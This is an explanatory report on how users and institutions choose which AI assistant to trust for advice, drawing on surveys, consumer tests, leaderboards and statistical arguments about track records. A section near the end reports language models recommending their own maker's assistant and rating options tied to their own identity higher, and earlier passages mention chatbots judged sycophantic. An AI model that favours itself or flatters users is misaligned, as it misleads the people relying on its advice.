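# How users and institutions choose which AI model to trust for advice

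## Choosing an AI advisor: the decision and its difficulty

An AI advisor is a computer system that people consult before making a decision. The most common kind is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which answers questions in ordinary language. Hospitals, law firms and governments also buy more specialised systems to advise their staff. Researchers have studied how people choose an AI advisor much less than what they do with its advice.

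Suppose a self-employed translator in the United States works from a spare bedroom and wants to know whether she can deduct part of her rent from her taxable income. She has four free assistants on her phone, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. She asks all four and gets two yeses and two noes, all equally fluent and confident. She knows the brands, has used one of the assistants for recipes, and has a friend who strongly recommends another, but none of that has much to do with tax law. More likely, she asks only the assistant she always uses and doesn't notice that she has made a choice.

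### How many people face the choice

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, 20% use them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. ChatGPT is used by 44% of adults, Gemini by 24%, Copilot by 17%, Meta AI by 14% and three smaller brands by 8% or less each. These shares add up to 116%, against 49% who use any chatbot, so the average user uses more than two. Sixty percent of adults also read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so they get an AI advisor along with their search engine.

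In June, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

*Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports a Gallup survey in which 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. About three-quarters of adults had sought any guidance, so that is 13% or 14% of all adults. Only 3% of adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, and no more than three in ten have even some. The poll reached 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in March and April, according to *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026), so sampling error is a minor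 concern.

Use follows confidence surprisingly loosely in these numbers. Seventy-nine percent of Americans have at least some confidence in professional financial advisors, yet only 32% of guidance-seekers had consulted one. Cost explains part of the gap, since professional advisors, unlike chatbots, charge money. The number of people who use an advisor is therefore poor evidence of what the public thinks of it, and even poorer evidence of how good it is.

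### Selecting an advisor and relying on one

Advisor selection means deciding which source of advice to consult. Reliance is how far a person follows the advice once they receive it. *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance* (2026), a survey by the market-research firm JD Power, gives a figure for each. It reports that 41% of Canadian AI users turn to AI for financial advice, and 73% act on it.

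*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. Trust can change while reliance stays the same. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, but also more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter the user regardless of merit. Donations did not differ between the conditions.

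According to Raees and Papangelis, research on how people make decisions with AI has mostly measured trust, and more researchers have started measuring reliance only recently. They usually do this with a judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines the switch rate as how often participants switch to the AI's answer when their first answer differed from it. It divides errors into over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the participant switches to, and under-reliance, the share of its right answers that the participant rejects. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system when other available evidence shows it is wrong, is a form of over-reliance.

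There are decent reasons to measure switching. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) used it to measure "trust" because what people report about their own trust may not match what they do. Switching is also easy to count when nobody knows the right answer. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants ruled on a budget, talked to an assistant that argued the budget was too high, and ruled again. The researchers counted a change to rejection as following the advice, without having to establish what the budget should have been.

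But an experiment of this kind assigns each participant an advisor. It can show whether people catch the advisor's mistakes, but not whether they would have picked that advisor over a better one. This omission matters most for the people who most need advice. If the translator cannot tell a right answer about tax from a wrong one, and so follows whatever she reads, she is right as often as her advisor and controls only which advisor she asks.

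A few recent studies let people choose their advisor. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 participants with a questionnaire and built three chatbot advisors for each of them. The first recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons from those values. The second recommended the same decision for reasons that did not match the participant's values, and the third gave matching reasons but recommended the opposite decision. After reading replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, participants most often wanted to ask the third advisor (40% of choices). For new tasks, participants chose no advisor 12% of the time when they would only be consulting it, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. So people may be willing to consult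 an advisor that they would not allow to act for them. Because dilemmas like these have no agreed right answer, the result cannot show whether anyone picked the better advisor.

### Services whose quality the buyer cannot check

Some services are hard to judge even after the customer has used them. Economists call these credence goods, and medical and financial advice are standard examples. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) defines them as services whose quality or quantity buyers find difficult to verify. Markets for credence goods tend to work badly. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes how experts regularly use their private knowledge to defraud or overcharge customers, and how some customers stay away as a result.

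The translator's question fits the definition well. If she follows a "yes", claims the deduction and hears nothing more, she learns little about whether the advice was right, because tax authorities audit few returns. If she follows a "no" that was wrong, she pays more tax than she owes, and nothing ever reveals the mistake. In both cases she lacks feedback, which means learning whether advice was right after acting on it. Health advice often has the same problem, since many symptoms clear up whatever the patient does.

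People seem to know this about themselves. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, found that half of US adults say they have at least some difficulty judging whether health information is accurate. Of those who get such information from chatbots, 18% call it extremely or very accurate, compared with 65% for information from doctors and other care providers. Yet in the later survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% of people who use chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% found it unhelpful. The surveys asked somewhat different groups, eight months apart, so the gap between the accuracy and helpfulness ratings is only suggestive. But we would expect such a gap if users can tell that an answer was quick and clear but not whether it was correct.

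Some AI advice is not a credence good, because users can judge its quality by trying it, as with a spreadsheet formula or a recipe. These checks are useful but can mislead, since users form their opinion of an assistant from the tasks they can check, and an assistant that is good with recipes is not necessarily good with tax.

### What a chooser can see

Since choosers can't see the quality of the advice, they rely on signals, which are anything they can observe and take as evidence of an advisor's quality. A signal is useful if better advisors show it more often than worse ones. Suppose the translator thinks assistant A is equally likely to be better or worse than assistant B. If A would show some feature 60% of the time if it were better and 30% of the time if it were worse, then seeing that feature should move her to two-to-one odds that A is better. If A would show the feature 90% of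 the time either way, as might be true of confident prose, she learns nothing from seeing it.

| Signal | When it would be informative |
|---|---|
| Brand | The company loses business when its advice is wrong, which requires that customers find out |
| Price | Dearer versions are more accurate on the buyer's kind of question, and not merely faster or less restricted |
| Default (the assistant already on the phone or in the office software) | Whoever set the default compared the alternatives for accuracy |
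| Leaderboard rank | The test questions resemble the user's own, or the people voting can recognise a right answer |
| Word of a friend or colleague | That person has checked answers against outcomes, and is not passing on someone else's opinion |
| Vendor's claims | An outsider has repeated the test and got a similar result |
| Stated confidence | The assistant is right more often when it expresses more confidence |
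| Agreement with the user | The user knows the subject, and the assistant does not agree with everybody |
| The user's own experience | Feedback arrives, and there is enough of it |

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, the trained systems underneath AI assistants, by people's votes or by scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Calibration is the match between an advisor's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. For example, a well-calibrated advisor is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. External validation, which can back up a vendor's claim, means testing the system on data from somewhere other than the place or group that built it, ideally with a tester who has no stake in the result.

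Brand is, in principle, a better reason to trust a model than it might seem, because a large company has a reputation to protect. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* points out, conversely, that the growing number of small firms selling access to language models have less reputation to lose and a real incentive to overcharge. But a seller's reputation suffers only if customers discover that they got a bad deal, and with a credence good they often don't.

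Those choosing a human expert can rely on a licence. Three-quarters of the adults Pasquini and colleagues surveyed consider it highly important that the people who give them health information have medical training, and 73% want openness about conflicts of interest. A certified financial planner has a legal duty to give the most fitting advice. No AI has such a duty, as one planner told Morga. Disclosure, in which a system's maker or a third party tells choosers about its quality, limits or conflicts of interest, could partly fill the gap.

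### Seven hundred graded answers

The user's own experience looks like the safest signal in the table because no vendor has influenced it. In its strict form, this experience is a track record, meaning past advice scored against what turned out to be correct. How long would the record have to be?

Suppose one advisor is right 71% of the time and another 64%. These are realistic figures for an experiment; the two AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust* had exactly these accuracies, over sequences of 30 problems. The translator collects *n* graded answers from each and compares the scores. She wants to hold the risk of seeing a difference between two equally good advisors to 5%, and to have an 80% chance of detecting the real difference if there is one (statisticians call this 80% power). The standard approximation is

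*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The squared sum is 7.84. The bracket is 0.71 × 0.29 plus 0.64 × 0.36, or about 0.436, and the denominator is 0.07 squared, or 0.0049. The answer is about 700 graded answers *from each advisor*.

The smaller the gap in accuracy between two advisors, the more answers a user needs to tell which is better. If they are right 80% and 60% of the time, about 80 answers from each are enough, so a user may well notice a really bad advisor. At 92% and 90%, it takes about 3,200 from each. Asking both advisors the same questions reduces the number needed, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If those make up a fifth of the total, about 320 shared questions are enough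 to compare the advisors at 71% and 64%.

This standard is arguably better suited to a journal article than to an individual like the translator, who only needs to do better than a coin toss. If she grades 30 answers from each advisor, the better one will be ahead about two times in three and the worse one about one time in four, with ties making up the rest. Choosing the worse advisor would give her seven more wrong answers in every hundred, which may be acceptable for questions about rent deductions. That is harder to accept for questions about symptoms, or when millions of people make the same choice.

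Even 30 graded answers are hard to collect, because the user has to find out whether each one was right. Someone who asks a single advisor one serious question a day and later learns the truth about one in ten needs 300 days to collect 30 graded answers, and about 19 years to collect 700. No individual user has such a record. It would also be of little use by the time it was complete, because companies replace the model behind a product name several times a year, and the early entries would describe a system that no longer exists.

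An institution can test a system more easily than an individual user can. A hospital that has thousands of patient records with known outcomes can run a new system on them and get the 700 graded cases it needs before it signs a contract. The result would hold for the version the hospital tested, on patients like its own.

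## What British and American users say about their choice

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked people why they had started using the AI tools they search with. It also tested six of those tools that month. Together, the results allow a rough comparison between people's reasons for choosing a tool and the quality of its advice.

### Reasons for taking up a tool

Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 4,189 UK adults, 51% of whom use AI tools to search for products, services or advice in their personal lives. For every tool, the most common reason for using it was that it is free. Other reasons varied by tool. Forty-six percent of ChatGPT's users took it up because it was well known, and 37% because they were curious. Twenty-seven percent of Gemini's users and 26% of Meta AI's said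 it was the default option in an app they were using, while 34% of Copilot's had already used it at work. The quality of the results was not a top reason for any tool. DeepSeek's users mentioned it most (29%), followed by ChatGPT's (28%), and Meta AI's mentioned it least (19%).

Those low figures for quality may not reflect why people keep using a tool, because Which? asked why they "took up" each one. Before using a tool, people can judge its answers only by hearsay. Someone who tried ChatGPT because it was famous and stayed because the answers seemed good could truthfully have ticked only "well known". So the survey mostly describes how people choose their first AI tool. But many stay with that first choice. Thirty-seven percent of ChatGPT's users search with no other AI tool, and only 23% of all AI searchers often or always check one tool's results against another's.

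### The same tools under test

Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, diet, consumer rights and travel. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (which includes warning people to see a professional), and combined the marks into a score out of 100. Perplexity, a lesser-known search assistant, came first with 71%. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, got 70%, Gemini 69% and Copilot 68%. ChatGPT, the most used of the six, got 64%, and Meta AI came last with 55%.

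Some of the mistakes could have cost people money. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes a question about how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", which contained a deliberate error. An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the yearly limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000, which could have put a saver in breach of the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. Another question asked how to claim a tax refund. ChatGPT and Perplexity gave links to companies notorious for their high fees, alongside the government's free service. A user who asked only these two questions would have preferred Meta AI, which had the worst overall score, to Perplexity, which had the best.

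Forty questions is also a small sample. Suppose a tool's scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a reasonable guess. The standard error of its average is then 20/√40, or about 3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two tools is about 4.5. On that assumption, only a gap of about 9 points or more would be hard to attribute to chance. Perplexity's 7-point lead over ChatGPT is smaller than that, while its 16-point lead over Meta AI is much larger. The true margins of error are probably a little narrower, because every tool answered the same questions (except AI Overviews, which appeared for only 28 of the 40), and some questions are hard for all of them.

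Such a ranking can be unstable. In a later test, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance. Gemini came first with 68%, followed by Copilot (66%), AI Overviews (63%), and ChatGPT and Perplexity (both 60%). Perplexity had fallen from first to joint last, though the change of subject, the passage of time or luck could each explain that. Google reasonably objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample. By the same rough calculation, two tools would have to differ by about 14 points on 15 questions before luck became an unlikely explanation, and only 8 points separated the highest score from the lowest.

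| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK adults who have ever searched with it | 47% | 22% | 21% | 18% |
| A common reason for taking it up, besides being free | Well known (46%) | Default in an app (27%) | Used it at work (34%) | Default in an app (26%) |
| Users who trust it a fair amount or a lot | 70–72% | 70–72% | 70–72% | 60% |
| Score on 40 consumer questions | 64% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
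| Score on 15 money questions | 60% | 68% | 66% | Not tested |

Which? concluded from its first test that some of the most popular tools are among the least reliable. That seems fair for Meta AI. The evidence against ChatGPT is thinner, although it scored below both Gemini and Copilot in each test. A more cautious conclusion is that popularity doesn't seem to be a good guide to quality, since ChatGPT, the most popular tool, finished fifth of six and then joint last of five. Users did show some discernment, since they trusted Meta AI less than the other three tools. Meta AI's gap from the others is the only large difference in quality in the table, and users could notice it from ordinary experience, whereas telling ChatGPT from Gemini would take hundreds of graded answers.

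Scores like these have another problem. They combine qualities a user can see, such as clarity, with ones a user can't, such as accuracy. The money test has a separate mark for each criterion. Perplexity got 68% for clarity but only 58% for accuracy. AI Overviews got the lowest mark for clarity (63%) but a higher mark for accuracy (61%) than Perplexity or ChatGPT. Someone choosing between Perplexity and AI Overviews by clarity would have picked Perplexity, the less accurate of the two.

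All these scores describe products that have since changed. When OpenAI replied to the first test, its default model was GPT-5, and by the second it was referring to GPT-5.5. OpenAI also said that its own testing, with ChatGPT's search function switched on, gave different results from those Which? reported in the money test. Which? notes that web search is often off by default, so a person may choose the right assistant and still get a worse version of it than its maker intended.

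### Fame and price

How accurate AI users think a tool is depends heavily on how well known it is. The polling company YouGov asks which tools give accurate or inaccurate information, and calculates a net score by subtracting the share who say "inaccurate" from the share who say "accurate". In YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), which covers March to July, ChatGPT leads with 7.3, ahead of Gemini (5.6) and Copilot (3.6). Both Which? tests put ChatGPT behind the other two.

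In both Britain and the United States, roughly half of ChatGPT's apparent lead over Claude, made by the company Anthropic, in accuracy comes from people not having heard of Claude. People who have never heard of an assistant cannot call it accurate, so they pull its score towards zero. Among all British AI users, ChatGPT scores 7.3 and Claude 1.9, a gap of 5.4 points. Among those who have heard of each brand (92.7% for ChatGPT and 36.6% for Claude), the scores are about 7.9 and 5.2, a gap of 2.7 points. YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT 16 points ahead of Claude among all American AI users, and the lead falls to about 8 points when each score counts only the people who know the brand. The American ranking also puts Siri, Apple's voice assistant, slightly above Copilot for accuracy (14.2 against 13.9), which is hard to explain by anything except familiarity.

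Advertising may also affect preference. The share of British AI users who like Gemini best rose from 7.0% in March to 11.4% in July, while Google was running a large campaign for it. YouGov rightly declines to attribute the rise to the advertisements, since Google was also changing the product. The March figures are also weak, because the smallest sample had little more than 100 people. But Gemini gained 6.8 points in the United States between February and July, so the British rise is probably real.

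Most people choose among free AI products, so they can't use price as a sign of quality, as buyers do in most markets. There is little evidence that those who pay get better advice. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 active users, mostly recruited through technology forums. ChatGPT's paying users rated their satisfaction at 3.87 out of 5, and its free users at 3.72. With 69 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance, and satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. Paid plans may well give more accurate answers to hard questions, but the Which? money test didn't check this because it covered only free versions.

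In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American AI users to choose between pairs of imaginary subscription plans. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices. The average participant would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep the company from training models on what they wrote. The plans differed only in price and these three features, not in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show what people would pay for better advice, or whether they would believe a company that offered it.

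### Defaults and the workplace

Google puts Gemini into its own apps and Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp and Instagram, so the companies that set the defaults are not neutral judges of the alternatives. In the Which? figures, almost the same share of Gemini's and Meta AI's users came through a default, but the two tools scored 14 points apart. A user could not have worked out which of the two scores to expect just from knowing that an assistant was the default.

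An employer looks like a better judge, since it has no assistant of its own to sell and may have tested several. According to PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, 78% of American consumers whose employer gives them an AI platform also use it for personal tasks. But many workers use AI that their employer didn't provide. In a survey that Ipsos (2026) conducted with the research group Epoch AI, 373 workers had used AI for work in the past week. Half of them had used a free service or their own subscription, a third had used one their employer provided, and 11% had used both.

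Copilot benefits the most from being provided by employers and schools. Zou found that 20% of its American users have a plan that an employer or school pays for, while only 8% pay for it themselves. Among ChatGPT users, 7% have a work or school plan and 25% pay for their own. In Britain, YouGov found that 15.9% of knowledge workers (such as doctors, lawyers and office staff) prefer Copilot to any other tool, compared with 8.6% of frontline workers such as drivers and carers.

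Whether an employer's choice of assistant is a good guide for private questions depends on why the employer chose it. An employer may reasonably buy Microsoft's Copilot because it works inside Word, Excel and Outlook and satisfies the security department. An assistant chosen for summarising meetings may also be good at explaining a rash or a tenancy agreement, but the employer didn't have to check that before buying it. Copilot's respectable scores in the two Which? tests suggest that its users did no worse than most, but they don't show that employers chose it for the quality of its advice.

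### Does use earn trust?

Zou's survey also gives the most detailed account of how Americans divide their questions among assistants. She recruited participants in June 2026 through Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take part in studies, and weighted the answers to match the ages and education of American AI users. ChatGPT is the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7% and Copilot for 4%.

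Zou's sample is probably keener on AI than the public it is meant to represent. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 6% of adults use Claude, or about 12% of the 49% who use any chatbot. In Zou's sample, 34% had used Claude in the past month. For Gemini the figures are 49% and 77%, while for ChatGPT they are close (90% and 86%). The gap seems to arise because people who join online panels try more assistants, a difference that weighting by age and education can't remove. Growth of the smaller brands in the four months between the surveys is a less likely explanation, because Claude's share would have had to nearly triple.

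Zou asked participants to rank companies by trustworthiness. Among people who used both assistants being compared, 59% ranked Claude above ChatGPT, 66% ranked Claude above Gemini, and 60% ranked ChatGPT above Gemini. Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Non-users were more likely to rank the bigger brands in their top three, with 54% doing so for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Zou concludes that trust in the smaller brands "has to be earned through use rather than inherited from reputation".

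The figures do not establish that people revise their opinion of an advisor after trying it, though it would be encouraging if they did. Zou surveyed everybody once, and people choose which assistants to use. Those who already trust Claude are more likely to use it, which would produce a gap in trust between users and non-users even if using it changed nobody's mind.

Self-selection could explain the whole gap if people who already trusted Claude were about two and a half times as likely to try it as people who did not, which would not be surprising. In Zou's sample, 79.4% had heard of Claude and 34.1% had used it, so about 43% of those who knew it were users. Claude was in the top three for 76% of users and 41% of the non-users who knew it, or 56% of everyone who knew it. If use had no effect on trust, and these 56% had felt the same way before anyone tried Claude, then 58% of them and 23%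 of the others would have to have taken it up to produce the observed gap. Zou acknowledges the problem and says that a trial or a study that follows people over time could settle it.

The comparison with ChatGPT also weakens the claim. Zou reports a 24-point gap between ChatGPT's users and non-users, which implies that about 78% of its users rank it in their top three, slightly more than the 76% for Claude. Claude's gap is bigger only because its non-users trust it less. Zou also describes ChatGPT's reputation as roughly matching or exceeding its users' experience, which is odd when its users trust it so much more than non-users do. Top-three rankings are also relative. Only 35% to 37% of each major assistant's users express trust in AI in general, so many of them may not have had much trust in the companies they ranked.

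Even if use does affect trust, we would not learn much from that about the quality of advice, because Zou studied which companies people believe will handle sensitive information responsibly. Someone could trust Anthropic with her medical history and still doubt what Claude says about it, or the reverse.

Zou works for Profound, which tracks how AI assistants describe brands and sells the results to marketing departments, along with Profound Agents, a product for acting on them. Fortune (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1 billion in February. Her job doesn't obviously give her a reason to favour Claude. If anything, a company that tracks many assistants benefits from a market where several of them matter, and her paper does emphasise how well the smaller ones compete with the larger ones. The connection is a reason to want someone else to replicate her results, but hardly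 a reason to dismiss them.

Satisfaction surveys are a partial check, and they disagree. YouGov surveyed both current and former users, so its results include people who were dissatisfied and stopped using an assistant. Insurance Business' *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* reports that Claude came first in the American results with a net score of 59.3, ahead of ChatGPT at 53.5. Claude also came first in Britain, with 56.2 against Gemini's 46.5, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*. But McIntyre (2026), in *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey*, reports that the American Customer Satisfaction Index, a long-running survey of many industries, put Gemini first with 76 out of 100, followed by Copilot with 74 and then Claude and ChatGPT with 73 each. Awan and colleagues found practically no difference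 between Claude (3.80 out of 5) and ChatGPT (3.78), with Gemini somewhat behind (3.51). If satisfaction tracked a clear difference in quality between the leading assistants, these surveys should agree more.

One pattern in Zou's data looks more like informed choice. Claude is the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of those who use AI for programming, not far behind ChatGPT's 39%. Programmers can run the code they get and see whether it works, feedback that people seeking tax or health advice usually lack. The pattern fits the idea that reputation matters less where users can check the answers, but it doesn't prove it, because programmers may differ from other users in other ways (Claude's users are younger, richer and more often male) and may simply copy one another's choice of assistant.

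Users often choose an assistant because other people recommend it. Awan and colleagues asked users to rate nine reasons for adopting each assistant on a scale from 1 to 5. For DeepSeek, a free Chinese assistant, word of mouth rated highest, at 4.02, while its interface and speed rated only 3.00 each. For Claude, suitability for work (3.84), answer quality (3.80) and word of mouth (3.71) were close together. A developer who recommends an assistant on a technology forum may well have tested it on code, but probably not on medical advice.

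In Britain, too, frequent chatbot users trust chatbots more. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that using a chatbot at least weekly was by far the strongest predictor of trusting its information. Depending on the topic, these regular users had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting it that other people had. If half of a group of occasional users trusted chatbots on health, fourfold odds would mean that four-fifths of otherwise similar regular users did. This survey also recruited through Prolific and covered a single point in time, so self-selection is as good an explanation here as it is for Zou's results. Its respondents were also keen on chatbots, with 93% having used one, compared with 58% in a survey Ipsos conducted for the BBC.

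Enock and Margetts show that people can consult a source without ranking it highly. On health issues, 67% of their respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat, but 80% trusted friends and family, 82% trusted online search and 97% trusted experts. They suggest that people may choose a source that is easy to reach and trusted enough over a better one that is harder to reach. That would fit the American figures on financial advice, where most people have some confidence in professional advisors but few consult them. It would also explain why being free comes first on every list of reasons in the Which? survey. People may be comparing the assistant with waiting three weeks for an appointment, and hardly with other assistants.

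### Staying with one assistant

Awan and colleagues say that switching assistants after a bad answer takes negligible effort, since anyone can open another browser tab, and 82% of the users they surveyed had used at least two assistants in the past six months. Zou's results are reason for more caution, because although four in five of her participants had tried a second assistant, only about 43% regularly used different assistants for different kinds of task. Trying another assistant is easy, but moving to it means leaving behind the conversations, files and preferences stored in the old one.

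In interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one participant stayed with Gemini for questions about hobbies because "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds" and teaching Claude the same things would have been too much trouble. Some participants blamed themselves when an answer fell short, thinking they had asked the question badly. That is sometimes true, but blaming themselves makes users even less likely to hold an assistant's failures against it.

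An assistant may give better advice when it already has information about the user, such as the list of medications for someone with a chronic illness. But this advantage comes from which assistant the person used first, and it grows with every conversation. After a year, even a better model may give that person worse answers at first, so a quick trial of the rival will tend to favour the assistant already in use.

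First impressions also seem to last. Among ChatGPT users in the survey by Awan and colleagues, the 100 who had started with it rated their satisfaction at 4.16 out of 5, while the 39 who had first used another assistant rated it at 2.82. The paper attributes the gap to habit and anchoring, the tendency to judge later things against the first one encountered. Some of the gap surely reflects who was still using ChatGPT. People who started with it and disliked it could leave and so not be counted, while some who came from a rival may still prefer the rival and use ChatGPT only for occasional tasks. Whatever the causes, both groups were rating the same product, so at least one group's rating is a poor guide to how good it is for someone else.

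### Asking an AI which AI to use

A user who doubts her assistant might ask it whether another would be better. In autumn 2026, Parikh asked 102 models to recommend a brand in each of 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers, repeating each question eight times (*How Language Models Learn Taste*, 2026). When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

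Both groups of models answered the same question about the same products, so the answer depends on who made the model. Parikh reports that AI companies' models generally favour their own company's assistant. The gap alone does not prove that Anthropic's models are wrong, since Claude might be the best assistant and the other models might fail to recognise it. But if Claude would recommend itself nine times in ten whether or not it suited the user best, its recommendation should barely change the user's mind.

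The bias seems to apply to the assistant itself and not to everything its maker sells. Parikh also found that Google's models recommend Google's search engine and its Chrome browser *less* often than other companies' models do, which fits poorly with commercial loyalty as an explanation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports this. Its models evaluated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, some of which were associated with the model's own identity, such as a chatbot "powered by" Gemini. The researchers also varied which model each one was told it was, and in 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. Because the researchers assigned the identities, these tests provide evidence of cause and effect, unlike Parikh's comparison between companies. The models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini,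 are old by now, but Parikh's much newer ones show a similar preference.

Asking a rival's model avoids the most obvious bias, unless the question is about that rival, but the answer may still be uninformed. Parikh gave one model, Claude Opus 5.5, access to web search and asked it for a recommendation in all 42 categories, and it never searched. Without searching, a model can draw only on what people had written about its competitors by the time its training ended, and the assistants available today may be newer than that.

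## Public leaderboards and test scores

Users can consult a public leaderboard instead of asking one assistant about another. The best known is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. Sacra, an investment research firm, counts 10 million visitors in June 2026 and 82 million votes since the site began.

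Arena, now a company backed by venture capital, raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year. Sacra notes that this revenue grows with the amount of testing that AI developers do, so Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since the firms that issue bonds pay for the ratings. The conflict is a good reason to want outsiders to check Arena's rankings, though it doesn't show that Arena favours its customers, and a reputation for doing so would ruin its business.

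### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Hiding the names removes the effect of fame, which distorts surveys of how accurate people think each brand is.

Arena can't simply count wins, because a model could win often by meeting weak opponents. Instead it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single rating. The method assumes that the difference between two ratings, *d*, determines how often the higher-rated competitor wins:

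*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *P* is the probability that voters prefer the higher-rated model. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Arena chooses the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. It counts a tie as one win and one loss, each with half the weight of an outright win (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). It then shifts all the ratings by the same amount so that one old model always has a fixed score. A rating of 1,400 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other ratings.

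Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 64% of the time, and B to model C 64% of the time. Each of these rates corresponds to a 100-point lead, so A is 200 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that voters would prefer A to C 76% of the time, even if they have never compared the two. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without testing every pair. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If A is better at programming and C is better at medicine, their overall ratings depend on how many visitors ask about each subject.

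| Lead in points | Share of comparisons the leader wins | Direct comparisons needed to detect the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 53% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57% | 380 |
| 100 | 64% | 100 |
| 200 | 76% | 30 |

The last column uses the same standard as the translator's 700 graded answers. With millions of votes, Arena can detect differences that no individual user would notice, and many of them are too small to matter to one. If the translator chose a model for its 20-point lead, voters like her would still prefer the other model's answer 47 times in 100.

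### What voters can judge

For many requests, the answer people prefer is probably the better one. Voters can tell whether an answer addresses their question, whether a joke is funny and, with a little effort, whether code runs. But they usually can't tell whether the answer to a question like the translator's is correct.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which ten laypeople and five physicians rated several models' answers to the kind of questions patients ask. The laypeople rated all the models favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, however, they placed more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. The lay group was too small and young (about 25 on average) to settle much, but the results give little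 reason to expect that votes on medical answers mainly reflect accuracy.

Length and formatting also affect votes. Arena offers an alternative ranking, Style Control, which estimates how much these features contribute to a model's success and removes their effect. This correction is sensible but can go too far, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including something important that the shorter one left out. Voters may also prefer answers that agree with them, and Style Control doesn't correct for that preference.

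An overall rating can also hide large differences in qualities that matter for advice. Arena separately tested more than 80 models on whether they challenge questions with false premises, like the Which? question about a £25,000 ISA allowance. The models' rates of clearly challenging the premise ranged from 2% to 91%. Someone who often gets the facts slightly wrong when asking for advice would probably learn more from that test than from the main ranking.

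### The two versions of Llama 4

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, the second highest on the leaderboard. The announcement said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but a reader could easily have missed that this was not the model Meta was releasing.

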